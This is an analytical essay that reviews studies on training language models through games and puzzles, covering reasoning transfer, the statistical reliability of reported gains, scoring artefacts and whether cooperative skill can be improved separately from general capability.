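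Yuan and colleagues ran a similar comparison with MARSHAL, using expert programs as the fixed opponents. They stress that a model trained on Kuhn Poker against a fixed opponent scored zero on all five other games, which they call strategic collapse. The model lost every game of tic-tac-toe and Connect Four and earned no points in Hanabi.

The same scores could result from a simpler failure, replying in the wrong format, which loses the game at once in MARSHAL. A model that had learned to answer every prompt with "bet" or "pass" would lose every game of tic-tac-toe, even if it could still reason well. By contrast, even a player who chose squares at random should occasionally win or draw in a test of 1,000 games, especially against a weak version of the opponent.

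The poker opponent was also an odd choice of teacher. It played a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. In Kuhn Poker, an equilibrium player bets with a Jack exactly one third as often as with a King. Putting $q = 1/3$ into the earlier formula for calling with a Queen gives

$$EV(\text{call}) = \frac{2(1/3 - 1)}{1 + 1/3} = -1,$$

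which is also the value of folding. The model loses one chip on average whichever it does, so the reward gives it no reason to prefer either. It still pays for blunders such as calling with a Jack, but the close decisions that might exercise its reasoning make no difference. In self-play the opponent's bluffing drifts above and below one third, and the choice matters again.

The results on the reasoning benchmarks, which Yuan and colleagues list in an appendix, show a different pattern from the game results. The averages in the fixed-opponent rows and in the last column are calculated from the individual scores. The last column leaves out AQUA-RAT, whose scores are doubtful.

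| Training | Average of seven | Average of six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe, self-play | 63.5 | 66.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe, fixed opponent | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| Kuhn Poker, self-play | 61.4 | 63.5 |
| Kuhn Poker, fixed opponent | 59.9 | 62.3 |

The best model here trained against a fixed tic-tac-toe program. It solved 15 of the 30 AIME problems, compared with 12 for the self-play version and 11 for the untrained model. These differences are small, but they are evidence against the view that an improving opponent is essential. The poker model that scored zero on every other game lost less than a point overall, so its reasoning probably had not collapsed.

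Self-play may matter more when several models work together. Yuan and colleagues seem to have swapped the fixed-opponent scores for debate and AutoGen, since each set closely resembles the other system's usual results. If we swap them back, the fixed-opponent models average 78.5 and 78.3 in AutoGen, below the untrained model's 79.1, while the self-play models reach 80.2 and 81.5. In debate, the self-play and fixed-opponent tic-tac-toe models both score 75.0, and the self-play poker model scores 2.5 points higher than the fixed-opponent one.

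SPIRAL and MARSHAL differ in their starting models, opponents and algorithms, so their results don't contradict each other outright. SPIRAL's base model had far more room to improve, and it improved only through self-play. MARSHAL started with a model that could already reason, and the type of opponent made little consistent difference to how well that model worked alone.

### Practice at modelling another agent

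Training on tic-tac-toe improved SPIRAL's base model about as much as training on poker did, even though tic-tac-toe has no hidden information. This counts against the idea that the gain comes from practice at inferring why another player acted, such as why a poker opponent bet or a Hanabi partner gave a clue. Single-player puzzles are a cleaner test, because they involve no other agent and training on them should therefore help much less if this idea is right.

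Wong, Deng and colleagues (*LogicPuzzleRL*, June 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model on each of seven kinds of puzzle, and another on all seven. They then gave the models seven mathematics tests.

| Puzzle | What the model has to do | Average in mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.5 |
| Zebra | Match people to houses, nationalities and so on from clues | 44.0 |
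| Sudoku | Fill a grid with digits | 44.9 |
| Cryptarithm | Find the digits that letters stand for in a sum | 45.0 |
| Magic square | Make rows, columns and diagonals add up equally | 45.2 |
| Graph connectivity | Say whether a network is all in one piece | 45.3 |
| Knights and knaves | Work out which speakers always lie | 45.8 |
| Nonogram | Uncover a picture from numbers beside the grid | 46.8 |
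| All seven | | 48.2 |

The combined training raised the score by 3.7 points without an opponent or partner. (Wong and colleagues also report a gain of 8.22%, which is relative to the starting score.) Knights and knaves is the closest to social reasoning, since the model has to decide whom to believe, but training on it produced a smaller gain than training on nonograms, which have no characters.

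The gains were uneven across benchmarks, however. Scores fell on GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva. More than half of the overall gain came from Gaokao 2024, where accuracy rose from 33.0% to 47.3%. Those percentages would fit a test of 91 questions, on which the model would have answered 13 more correctly. It solved two more problems on AIME and three more on AMC.

The puzzle training also gave the model more help than SPIRAL's games did. The reward covered the format and the correctness of intermediate steps as well as the final answer, so the model could earn credit for a sound derivation. The puzzles got harder once the model's accuracy passed a set level. A program can therefore raise the difficulty without an opponent, although the main comparison doesn't show how much the rising difficulty contributed to the gain.

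In *Play to Generalize*, published the same month, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) used their ViGaL method to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text, on two visual games. In Rotation, a single-player game, the model is given two pictures of an object and has to identify whether the second shows it turned by 90 or 180 degrees.

Snake is a less clear-cut case because it involves a rival. Two snakes move around a 10×10 grid, collecting apples and trying not to crash. For training, a separate program played both snakes to generate 36,000 positions, and the model had to name the best and worst next move in each. No rival responds to the model's choices, so the training works like a set of puzzles with checkable answers.

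| Tests | Untrained | Snake | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with images | 47.7 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
| CLEVR+ (arithmetic on scenes of 3D objects) | 54.9 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

Training on Rotation helped about as much as training on Snake overall, so the rival snake probably isn't the source of the gain. On MathVerse, one of the mathematics tests, Snake helped more with coordinates and algebraic expressions, and Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. This difference is some of the best evidence for the first explanation, that models carry particular skills from a game into mathematics.

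Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o to write hints for the training prompts, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid, so the model practised arithmetic with coordinates partly because it was instructed to. Without hints, training on Snake raised the mathematics score by 0.3 points instead of 1.7, and the geometry score by 5.3 instead of 10.2. Most of the CLEVR+ gain remained without hints. When random moves replaced the correct answers in training, almost all of the gain across mathematics, geometry and CLEVR+ disappeared.

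Training without games can also produce the large CLEVR+ gain. Two versions of the same starting model, which other groups trained on ordinary reasoning problems with images, scored 82.4 and 83.4. Xie and colleagues also report that their model beat MM-Eureka, a model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry and 0.5 points on the mathematics tests. The geometry lead comes entirely from one of the two geometry tests, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8% and the starting model scored 45.6%. A fault in how MM-Eureka presented its answers seems a more likely cause of its low score than such a loss of ability.

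*LogicPuzzleRL* and ViGaL's Rotation game show that training can produce some gain without social interaction. GAMESMITH supports the same conclusion, since training on ordinary reasoning problems did nearly as well as training on games at the same budget. But single-player practice doesn't always carry over to mathematics, as the Tetris and Sokoban results in *lmgame-Bench* show.

None of this rules out an extra benefit from having an opponent. The 3.7-point gain on one model's mathematics tests isn't comparable to the 10.5-point gain on another model's eight benchmarks, and neither puzzle study trained the same model by self-play for comparison. A fair test would train one copy of a base model on nonograms and another on an equal amount of Kuhn Poker, with the same algorithm and no hints.

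### Abilities the model already had

The elicitation explanation is about what the model could do before training, so the test for it is pass@k with many attempts. Two kinds of training could raise the single-attempt score on a ten-problem test equally.

| | Three easy problems | Five hard problems | Two very hard problems | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% each | 5% each | 0% each | 29.5% | about 80% |
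| After elicitation | 95% each | 40% on three, 0% on two | 0% each | 40.5% | about 60% |
| After gaining new ability | 95% each | 20% each | 10% each | 40.5% | about 100% |

With one attempt per problem, both trained models appear to have improved equally. With 128 attempts, the elicited model solves fewer problems than the original, because it mostly uses the approaches that worked most often and has dropped some that rarely worked. The other model solves the two problems that the original never could.

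The RLVR models that Yue and colleagues tested behaved like the elicited model here, which suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably.

A model given many attempts may get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 128 random guesses have about a 12% chance of including the right one. The problem is much worse on multiple-choice tests. With ten options, as on most MMLU-Pro questions, 32 random guesses include the right answer about 97% of the time, so pass@k is nearly useless there. The solutions that Yue and colleagues checked by hand partly address this concern.

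Another objection is that the models may not have trained for long enough, or on varied enough problems, to find new methods, so the finding may not apply to longer or more varied training. Games would be a good way to test this because they provide an unlimited supply of problems, although SPIRAL's gains levelled off in longer runs.

Even if training only elicits an ability the model already had, the gain still matters in practice. Someone who asks a model one question gets one answer, so a rise in accuracy from 5% to 40% is valuable to them.

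Neither SPIRAL nor MARSHAL includes a pass@k test. The closest test comes from Ramesh and colleagues, who trained a model on rated Hanabi moves. The model's average AIME score rose slightly, but the number of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts did not increase. Elicitation predicts this result, though ten attempts are few and the training wasn't self-play.

The test would take almost no extra work for SPIRAL. Liu and colleagues already sample 32 answers to every AIME and AMC problem to average the scores. If they kept those answers, they could count how many problems each model solved at least once, before and after training.

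Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from combining games with ordinary mathematics training. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on games alone, on 12,000 mathematics problems alone, and on one followed by the other, in each order.

| Training | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Games | 44.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 46.0 |
| Games, then mathematics | 46.5 |
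| Mathematics, then games | 48.1 |

(The last figure is calculated from the individual scores; the published table has 47.9.) Training on games alone added 10.5 points, and training on mathematics alone added 12.0. If they had improved different things, training on both might have added about 22 points, but it added 12.5 in one order and 14.1 in the other. Whichever came second added only about two points. So games and mathematics problems mostly produce the same improvement. The simplest explanation is that both draw out abilities from pretraining, but both could also teach the same new habits, and only a test like pass@k would distinguish these possibilities.

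Results from the instruction-tuned model of the same family and size support the same conclusion. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 74 before any games. Its published average rose by 1.8 points after SPIRAL's training, though the individual scores imply a rise of only 1.0. This comparison keeps the model family the same, whereas the earlier one between Qwen and Llama varied both the family and the kind of model. The instruction-tuned model evidently already had much of what the base model gained from games, though starting at 74 also left it less room to improve.

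SPIRAL's training records suggest that the base model first had to learn to give a clear answer without rambling. At step 0, its games lasted 1.69 moves on average, and the second player won 57.3% of them. Even one hand of Kuhn Poker takes at least two moves, and tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many games must have ended immediately, probably because the first player wrote no valid move. By step 128, the average game lasted 7.63 moves, and the reasoning before each move had shrunk from 4,061 tokens to 1,609. Short reasoning and a clear answer were the surest way to win early in training, and they also help on a mathematics test.

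Not all practice elicits this ability, however. The models that played Kuhn Poker against Mistral and Gemini also had to give clear, legal moves, but they got worse at competition mathematics. The theory fits SPIRAL's results only if it includes the opponent. In that version, pretraining supplies most of the ability, and playing a well-matched opponent is one way to make the model use it.

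## How much of the reported gain is real, and how far does it reach?

MARSHAL's two headline gains, up to 10.0 points on AIME and 7.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, are each small enough to be luck. SPIRAL's gain is too large to be luck, but it starts from a low score that depends heavily on how the untrained model is tested.

### Three questions on one exam

AIME 2024 has 30 questions. In AutoGen, where agents work on a problem together, the untrained Qwen3-4B answered 17 of them correctly. MARSHAL's generalist, which had trained on all three games, answered 20. If each model answers each question once, and we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

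$$\sqrt{\frac{0.567 \times 0.433}{30} + \frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{30}} \approx 0.125,$$

or 12.5 points, which is more than the gain itself. On these assumptions, two equally good models would differ by three or more questions about half the time.

The GPQA-Diamond result comes from the debate system, MAD, whose correct answers rose from 75 to 90 out of 198. The same formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points, so the gain is about 1.5 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 13% of the time.

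Yuan and colleagues tested the generalist on seven benchmarks in each of two systems, and these are also the largest of the 14 gains. If training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one gain of 1.5 standard errors or more would be about 60%.

### Pairing and repeated attempts

Treating the runs as independent may be too strict, because both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison uses only the questions where the result changed. If $b$ questions went from wrong to right and $c$ went from right to wrong, the net gain is $b - c$. If training made no difference, the standard error of that gain is about $\sqrt{b + c}$.

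Comparing results question by question can't make the AIME gain statistically significant. Even in the best case, where three questions improved and none got worse, three changes would all go the same way by chance one time in four. The GPQA gain might be significant. A net gain of 15 questions would pass the usual 5% threshold if, say, 36 questions improved and 21 got worse, but not if 56 improved and 41 got worse. Yuan and colleagues publish only the totals, so either is possible.

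Averaging $k$ attempts at each question divides the error from random word choice by $\sqrt{k}$. Yuan and colleagues don't state how many attempts they used, but all 18 AIME scores in their main table are multiples of one thirtieth, which is what a single attempt at each of 30 questions would produce.

SPIRAL averaged 32 attempts on the same exam, so random word choice adds an error of at most 1.6 points to its ten-point gain. A gain of this size is therefore fairly strong evidence in SPIRAL but weak evidence in MARSHAL.

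Averaging a score over more attempts doesn't remove the random variation between training runs. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three random seeds, its AIME 2024 score averaged 18.8% and varied by about 2.5 points, even though each score was an average of 32 attempts. Yuan and colleagues report one result per model, so this variation can't be estimated from their results.

Tabacof and Joglekar estimated the error more carefully in their bargaining study. They tested every seller on the same 1,152 negotiations, using 64 random seeds in nine kinds of sale with each of two buyers. The 18 negotiations that share a seed are not independent, so the researchers resampled whole seeds 10,000 times to estimate the error. For their largest seller at the standard learning rate, the gain was 0.078 on a scale from −0.3 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0.064 to 0.092. They note that this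 interval leaves out variation between training runs, since they trained each seller only once per setting.

### Is MARSHAL's average gain luck?

The generalist's average gain is 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in AutoGen, with standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.2 points by the same method. Chance affects these averages only slightly less than it affects the gain on any single benchmark. More than half of the uncertainty comes from AIME, because the average gives its 30 questions as much weight as the 1,319 in GSM8K.

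The results for Qwen3-8B make luck a less likely explanation. Its average rose by 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in AutoGen. The four gains across both models average 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 if they are independent. They aren't fully independent, since they come from only two trained models and the same questions. Still, MARSHAL probably produces a small improvement of between one and five points in these multi-agent systems.

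One of the 8B scores also looks wrong. The untrained model's AMC score in AutoGen is 89.19%, which matches 33 correct answers out of 37 but is impossible for one attempt at each of 40 questions. Three questions seem to be missing from the count. If the model failed them, its true score was 82.5%, and the gain from training was larger than reported.

### The algebra test

MARSHAL's gains for a model working alone are much harder to believe, because 1.74 points of the generalist's 2.05-point gain come from the doubtful AQUA-RAT scores. Comparing tests shows whether the marking program or the length limit is more likely to have caused those scores.

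| Test | Kind of answer | Marking software for the model alone | Untrained, alone | Untrained, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Written out | Qwen2.5-Math scripts | 87.6 | 90.2 |
| GSM8K | Written out | Qwen2.5-Math scripts | 94.6 | 95.9 |
| AQUA-RAT | Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-Math scripts | 39.8 | 80.7 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-Math scripts | 57.1 | 87.4 |
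| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple choice | lm-evaluation-harness | 39.4 | 37.9 |

The large gaps appear only where the Qwen2.5-Math scripts grade multiple-choice questions. The scripts may, for example, fail to match a model's numerical answer with the letter of the correct option. The limit of 8,192 tokens per reply is a less likely cause, because it applied in every setting and should have lowered scores more on MATH500, whose problems generally need longer solutions than AQUA-RAT's.

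The gain also shrinks when different software scores the answers. On AQUA-RAT, the generalist scored 12.2 points above the untrained model when working alone, but only 3.1 points above it in debate and 1.6 in AutoGen. On MMLU, it scored 2.8 points higher alone, 0.1 lower in debate and 0.3 higher in AutoGen. The game training probably made the model's answers easier for one set of scoring scripts to parse. Rescoring the saved replies with a different program would show whether it did.

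### SPIRAL's starting score

In SPIRAL's main result, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 11.3 points on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. That is about 18 standard errors, too large a gain to be luck. It is harder to know what the model could do before it played any games.

In June 2025, Liu and colleagues reported that training on all three games raised a model's MATH500 score by 8.4 points. In their revised paper of March 2026, the gain was 4.8 points. It fell mostly because the same untrained model scored 73.4% in the revised paper, up from 65.8%.

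The revision also reversed the result for negotiation. Adding the trading game to the other two slightly lowered the benchmark average in the 2025 version but raised it from 41.3 to 44.5 in the 2026 version. That 3.2-point gain is several times the variation between random seeds, so conclusions about what a particular game adds depend on how the researchers ran and scored the tests.

GAMESMITH (Li and colleagues) provides an outside check on SPIRAL (Liu and colleagues) because it tested the same untrained model. That model averaged 42.9% on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro in GAMESMITH, compared with 38.9% in SPIRAL. SPIRAL's trained model averaged 49.3% on these two tests, a gain of 10.4 points over SPIRAL's starting score but only 6.4 over GAMESMITH's. On mathematics, the untrained model scored lower in GAMESMITH, averaging 32.5% compared with about 37% in SPIRAL, although the two papers may have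 used different AIME and AMC exams. These differences show that the test set-up alone can move a base model's score by four or five points, nearly half of SPIRAL's headline gain, although mixing scores from two set-ups isn't a proper way to measure a gain.

Liu and colleagues gave the untrained base model worked examples in the prompt but tested the trained models without any. Examples usually help a base model answer in the right form, so this choice may have made the gain look smaller. Nothing suggests that they deliberately chose a weak comparison.

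But the examples didn't always solve the problem. Octothinker-8B, the Llama model with extra pretraining, scored 22.1% on GPQA-Diamond before the games, when guessing among the four options would give about 25%. After training it scored 33.8%, and its MMLU-Pro score rose from 30.8% to 49.3%. These two multiple-choice tests account for 3.8 points of its 8.0-point average gain. A model that scores no better than guessing may know little science, or it may know some but fail to give a readable answer, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

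SPIRAL's game results raise the same doubt. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the untrained base model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games and 21.5% of its Kuhn Poker games, while a program that chose moves at random won 24.5% and 31.3%. This again suggests that the untrained model lost many games by making invalid moves. In Pig Dice, the untrained model won 0.2% of games, while an instruction-tuned model with no practice at these games won 97.6%.

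Over all six games, SPIRAL's trained model won 59.5% and the instruction-tuned model won 57.6%. So 400 steps of self-play brought the base model to roughly the level that ordinary further training reaches without any games. This is a real improvement for someone starting from a base model, but much weaker evidence that games teach something ordinary training doesn't.

### Would random rewards have worked too?

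In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning could raise the scores of Qwen models even when the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must come from something already in the model. Liu and colleagues describe one possibility, that the training makes certain behaviours of the base model more frequent. SPIRAL's largest gains came from Qwen models, so rewards based on game results might have helped them no more than random rewards would have.

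Liu and colleagues reply that training collapsed when they trained a model against an opponent that moved at random. They regard the rewards from these games as similar to spurious ones. But the rewards still depended on how well the model played. A model that plays tic-tac-toe sensibly beats a random player more often than one that doesn't, and unreadable moves still score poorly. The collapse shows that training against this opponent worked badly, but not what random rewards would have done.

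The runs against Mistral and Gemini lowered the benchmark average, so training on just any series of poker results isn't enough to raise the scores.

A direct test would keep self-play unchanged but decide each properly finished game by coin toss, with unreadable moves still losing. If mathematics scores rose as much as before, the model would not have needed to learn anything about winning to improve. If they stayed flat, Liu and colleagues could rule out the idea that this model improved without learning to win.

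### Other families and attempts at replication

If the gain depended on something specific to Qwen models, other model families should gain little. The table compares families, using only gains from self-play with SPIRAL's three games and its method of computing the advantage. Li and colleagues' models had first learned to imitate a stronger model's play, so their figures show what self-play added after that. Because a strong model has less room to improve, the last column divides the gain by the share of questions the model got wrong before self-play.

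| Study | Starting model | Family | Training before self-play | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen | Pretraining only | 10.5 | 16% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen | Pretraining only | 10.1 | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | Octothinker-8B | Llama | Extended pretraining | 8.0 | 11% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen | Instruction tuning | 1.0 | 4% |
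| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen | Distillation | 1.4 | 4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama | Instruction tuning | 2.0 | 3% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen | Imitation of games | 1.9 | 5% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen | Imitation of games | 0.4 | 1% |
| Li and colleagues | GLM-4-9B | GLM | Instruction tuning, then imitation of games | 1.1 | 3% |
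| Li and colleagues | Mistral-Nemo | Mistral | Instruction tuning, then imitation of games | 0.2 | Under 1% |

Here too, a model's earlier training matters more than its family. The three base models, which had only been through pretraining, made 11% to 17% fewer errors after training, while no other model's errors fell by more than about 5%. Having too few errors left to fix doesn't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 76% of the questions wrong before training and still improved very little. None of these studies tried SPIRAL's method on a base model from the GLM or Mistral families.

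The small gains are also uncertain. In Liu and colleagues' main table, the DeepSeek model's average rises from 60.4% to 61.8% after training on the games. But a passage about combining SPIRAL with other training gives the average after the games as 59.3%, which would be a decline.

None of the later studies repeats SPIRAL exactly and gets the same result. The closest attempt, the rerun in STRATAGEM, gained 4.4 points, less than half the original's 9.2.

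Li and colleagues also tried SPIRAL's way of computing the advantage on their larger collection of games. Scores rose early, then fell well below the starting point for most of the training, and the best version of the model usually came within the first 40 of 200 steps. Two of the four models, Mistral-Nemo and GLM, finished slightly below where they began. Adding more games to SPIRAL's method can therefore undo its benefits, but this result doesn't count against the original version, which kept a running average for only three games.

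Yuan and colleagues' comparison model, trained by SPIRAL's method, improved its average score on the reasoning tests, even with AQUA-RAT excluded. But when it moved first at Kuhn Poker against a player using an equilibrium strategy, it lost 0.30 chips per game, while the untrained model lost 0.15. Over 1,000 games, that gap is unlikely to be luck. The poker prompts may have differed from those used in training, which could have hurt the model's play. If that doesn't explain the larger loss, reasoning scores can rise while poker play gets worse, so the gain can't come from playing poker well.

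### Old exam questions in the training data

A benchmark is also less trustworthy if its questions were in the model's pretraining data, which researchers call contamination. SPIRAL's self-play can't have added any benchmark questions, because the games don't contain them. But if the model had already learned the answers, training that makes its replies more orderly might help it retrieve them, which would look like better reasoning.

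Newer questions are less likely to have leaked, so contamination should produce larger gains on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025. Two of the five models in SPIRAL's main table, both Qwen base models, fit this pattern. The 4B model gained 10.1 points on AIME 2024 and 7.1 on AIME 2025, and the 8B model gained 14.1 and 5.6. The other three models gained slightly more on AIME 2025.

When averaged over three training runs, the difference for the 4B model almost disappears, with gains of 9.2 points on the 2024 exam and 8.8 on the 2025 exam. That leaves only the difference for the 8B model, which comes from a single run and two sets of 30 questions that may differ in difficulty. These scores are therefore little evidence of contamination, but they can't rule it out for MATH500, whose problems have been public since 2021.

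MARSHAL's AIME results all use the 2024 exam. Testing its models on a later year's exam as well would take little effort and double the number of questions.

### Larger models

Most of the models that researchers have trained on games and then tested on reasoning have between four and fourteen billion parameters. The frontier models of 2026 are far stronger and score near the maximum on several of the tests. Even small models come close on some of them. Before its debate training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.0% on MATH500 and 96.4% on GSM8K, so neither test could show much improvement.

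Research on ordinary mathematics training gives some idea of what might happen at larger sizes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They found that the share of wrong answers, $L$, followed the rule

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

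Here $X$ is the amount of computation or data, $N$ is the number of parameters, $E(N)$ sets the model's starting level, and $k(N)$ measures how quickly errors fall as training continues. If $k$ is 0.1, doubling $X$ multiplies the errors by $2^{-0.1}$, or about 0.93. As models get larger, $k$ rises toward a ceiling, $K_{\max}$. A model with $N_0$ parameters learns at half the maximum rate, and a model nine times as large learns at 90% of it. In practice, the benefit of size began to diminish above 32 billion parameters. The same kind of curve fitted Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters.

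Reinforcement learning still works in models many times larger than SPIRAL's, but Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics hardly helped with other subjects. Scores on coding and science questions rose only slightly, and larger models got worse at a logic puzzle as training went on. SPIRAL trains on games and tests on mathematics, so a large model might become excellent at poker without getting any better at algebra. Huan and colleagues found much broader benefits from training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics, though neither study used games.

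Tan and colleagues also found that, with the total amount of training held fixed, training on a twenty-fifth of the problems 25 times each worked about as well as training on all of them once, while 100 repetitions led to overfitting. The unlimited supply of games is therefore less useful to a developer who already has a few thousand good mathematics problems to reuse.

Comparisons between sizes are also weakened because the best training settings may differ from one model to another. When Tabacof and Joglekar used one learning rate for every size, the gain from bargaining practice rose steadily from 0.001 for the smallest seller to 0.078 for the largest. With the rate tripled, the 4.5-billion-parameter seller gained 0.089 and the 31-billion-parameter seller 0.080, so the apparent effect of size was partly an effect of the learning rate.

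Liu and colleagues used the same settings for all their models. If those settings suited some models better than others, that could partly explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little and why the 4B and 8B Qwen models gained nearly the same amount. Anyone who tries SPIRAL on a much larger model would need to test several learning rates before concluding whether games help it.

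## Does the transfer show that cooperative skill cannot be advanced separately?

A critic of cooperative AI could turn the results on games into an argument against the whole plan:

1. Training on multi-agent games raises a model's scores on general reasoning tests.
2. It does so because the games train cooperative or strategic skill.
3. That skill therefore shares components with general reasoning.
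4. So nobody can raise one without raising the other.
5. So work on cooperative skill gives safety no advantage over general capability.

No one seems to have published this argument in full. The five steps are a reconstruction, and the two measures of spillover defined below are new. Published discussion mostly concerns a related question. Dafoe and colleagues ask whether researchers can separate gains in cooperative skill from gains in coercive skill, and the Cooperative AI Foundation treats it as an open question whether differential development is possible.

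The argument fails as it stands because the evidence for step 2 is weak and step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. The weaker conclusion that some training for cooperation also improves skills useful well beyond it still holds. It is hard to say how large that effect is, since hardly any study measures both cooperation and those other skills.

Step 1 is the safest of the five for base models, though models that had already had further training gained little from games.

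### Did cooperative skill cause the gain?

Most of the games in this literature reward a model for beating an opponent, and training on single-player puzzles also raised mathematics scores.

Yuan and colleagues trained two comparison models for MARSHAL that provide a more direct test, because both got worse at the cooperative game. One trained on all three games, including Mini Hanabi, but computed the advantage as SPIRAL does. The other used MARSHAL's method on only the two competitive games. The table shows changes in points from the untrained Qwen3-4B.

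| Training | Mini Hanabi | Average in debate | Average in AutoGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three games, MARSHAL's method | +24.3 | +3.5 | +3.0 |
| All three games, SPIRAL's advantage | −5.1 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| Two competitive games, MARSHAL's method | −5.5 | +2.8 | +1.2 |

If the Hanabi score is a fair measure of cooperative skill, about two fifths of the gain in AutoGen and at least half of the gain in debate can appear without any improvement in that skill. The benchmark averages have standard errors of around two points, so any one of these gains could be due to chance. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the gains required better cooperation.

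A defender of step 2 can point out that its wording is "cooperative or strategic", and that training on tic-tac-toe alone greatly improved a model's Hanabi score. Competitive games may therefore build skills needed for cooperation.

That is probably right, but tic-tac-toe can teach skills, such as planning ahead, that are useful with or without a partner. So the result suggests that general skills improve cooperation. Step 4 depends on the reverse claim, that any training which improves cooperation must also improve general skills.

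### Shared components don't make two skills inseparable

A toy model shows what is missing between steps 3 and 4. Let $G$ be a model's general score and $C$ its cooperative score, and suppose that each is the sum of two parts:

$$G = s + u, \qquad C = s + v.$$

Here $s$ is the shared part, which might include planning and following instructions. The part $u$ helps only on general tests, and $v$ helps only when working with partners. Training that raises $s$ by 1 and $v$ by 3 raises the cooperative score by 4 and the general score by 1. Step 3 is only the claim that $s$ exists. Step 4 also requires that $v$ be negligible or impossible to train.

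The Hanabi study by Ramesh and colleagues is the best evidence from training that $v$ is worth something. Their model improved much more at Hanabi and the group guessing game than at mathematics. Although the model started from a fairly high level in mathematics, it still failed about half of its attempts at AIME problems, so it had room to improve.

Changing the prompt is an even cleaner way to raise cooperative performance alone. *The Collaboration Tax*, from August 2026, measures how much models lose when they have to work in pairs. Each agent sees part of a problem, and the two must talk to put the parts together. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compares three scores for each model: one agent with the whole problem, one agent with both partial views, and two copies with one view each. This divides the loss in two:

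$$s_{\text{whole}} - s_{\text{pair}} = (s_{\text{whole}} - s_{\text{both views}}) + (s_{\text{both views}} - s_{\text{pair}}).$$

The first bracket is the loss in score when one agent has to merge the two views, which is a reasoning task. The second is the further loss when two agents have to coordinate. Suppose a model scores 0.70 with the whole problem, 0.66 with both views and 0.46 in a pair. It loses 0.04 from merging and 0.20 from coordinating, so coordinating accounts for 83% of the total loss.

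The real figures are close to those invented ones. With eleven models pooled, a single agent recovered 93% to 99% of its full score from the two partial views, and coordination accounted for 80% to 86% of the loss. Changing the prompt, without changing the model's parameters, then recovered a substantial part of that loss. A new prompt can't make the model better at algebra when someone else uses it with an ordinary prompt, so the change raised cooperative performance without improving the model itself.

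The critic can answer that a prompt only draws out ability the model already had, and that developers will eventually run out of such ability. This does limit how far prompting can go. But much of the gain from game training may also come from drawing out existing ability, so the critic can't dismiss prompts for this reason and still cite SPIRAL as evidence.

Programs built for one game can cooperate well without any general reasoning ability. Ramesh and colleagues cite R3D2, a text-based agent trained for Hanabi, which scores at least 20 with two to four players. None of the general language models in their tests averaged that much. But R3D2 can't negotiate a contract, and people who want cooperative AI usually want skills that work in many settings. A skill is likely to need more general reasoning as the number of settings it has to work in grows.

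Spillover also depends on the training method, so large spillover from SPIRAL does not prove that every way of training cooperation will produce it.

### What a mathematics test would miss

The best case for step 4 comes from skills that cooperation needs and mathematics tests hardly measure. In Hanabi, a player has to remember who knows what as cards move, clues arrive and the deck shrinks. Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini rate how accurately two players, Grok-3-mini and o4-mini itself, tracked this in their notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's scored 0.25, so favouritism towards its own work can't explain the ranking. When the models had to rely on their own notes, Grok-3-mini's average Hanabi score was also higher, at 14.9 against 11.3. Two models are too few to show that tracking caused the difference, but the researchers' examples of failed play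 also suggest that it did.

Keeping track of a changing situation is a general skill that a model needs to debug a long program or follow the events in a novel. After training on Hanabi, the model got better at following events through the long texts of EventQA. An AIME problem is only a few lines long, and nothing in it changes while the model is working, so the flat AIME score is weak evidence about this kind of spillover.

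Skill at making inferences about other people may also transfer unnoticed. Ramesh and colleagues warn that a better ability to model others' beliefs could also serve social engineering or manipulation, but none of their four outside tests measures either. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *7 Back-fire Risks*, a unit of its course on the field, goes further and describes essentially every capability that gives influence over others as dual-use, including the ability to punish those who break norms. By that standard, a model that became more manipulative without improving at algebra would be a worse outcome than the reverse, and the benchmarks in this literature would mostly fail to detect it.

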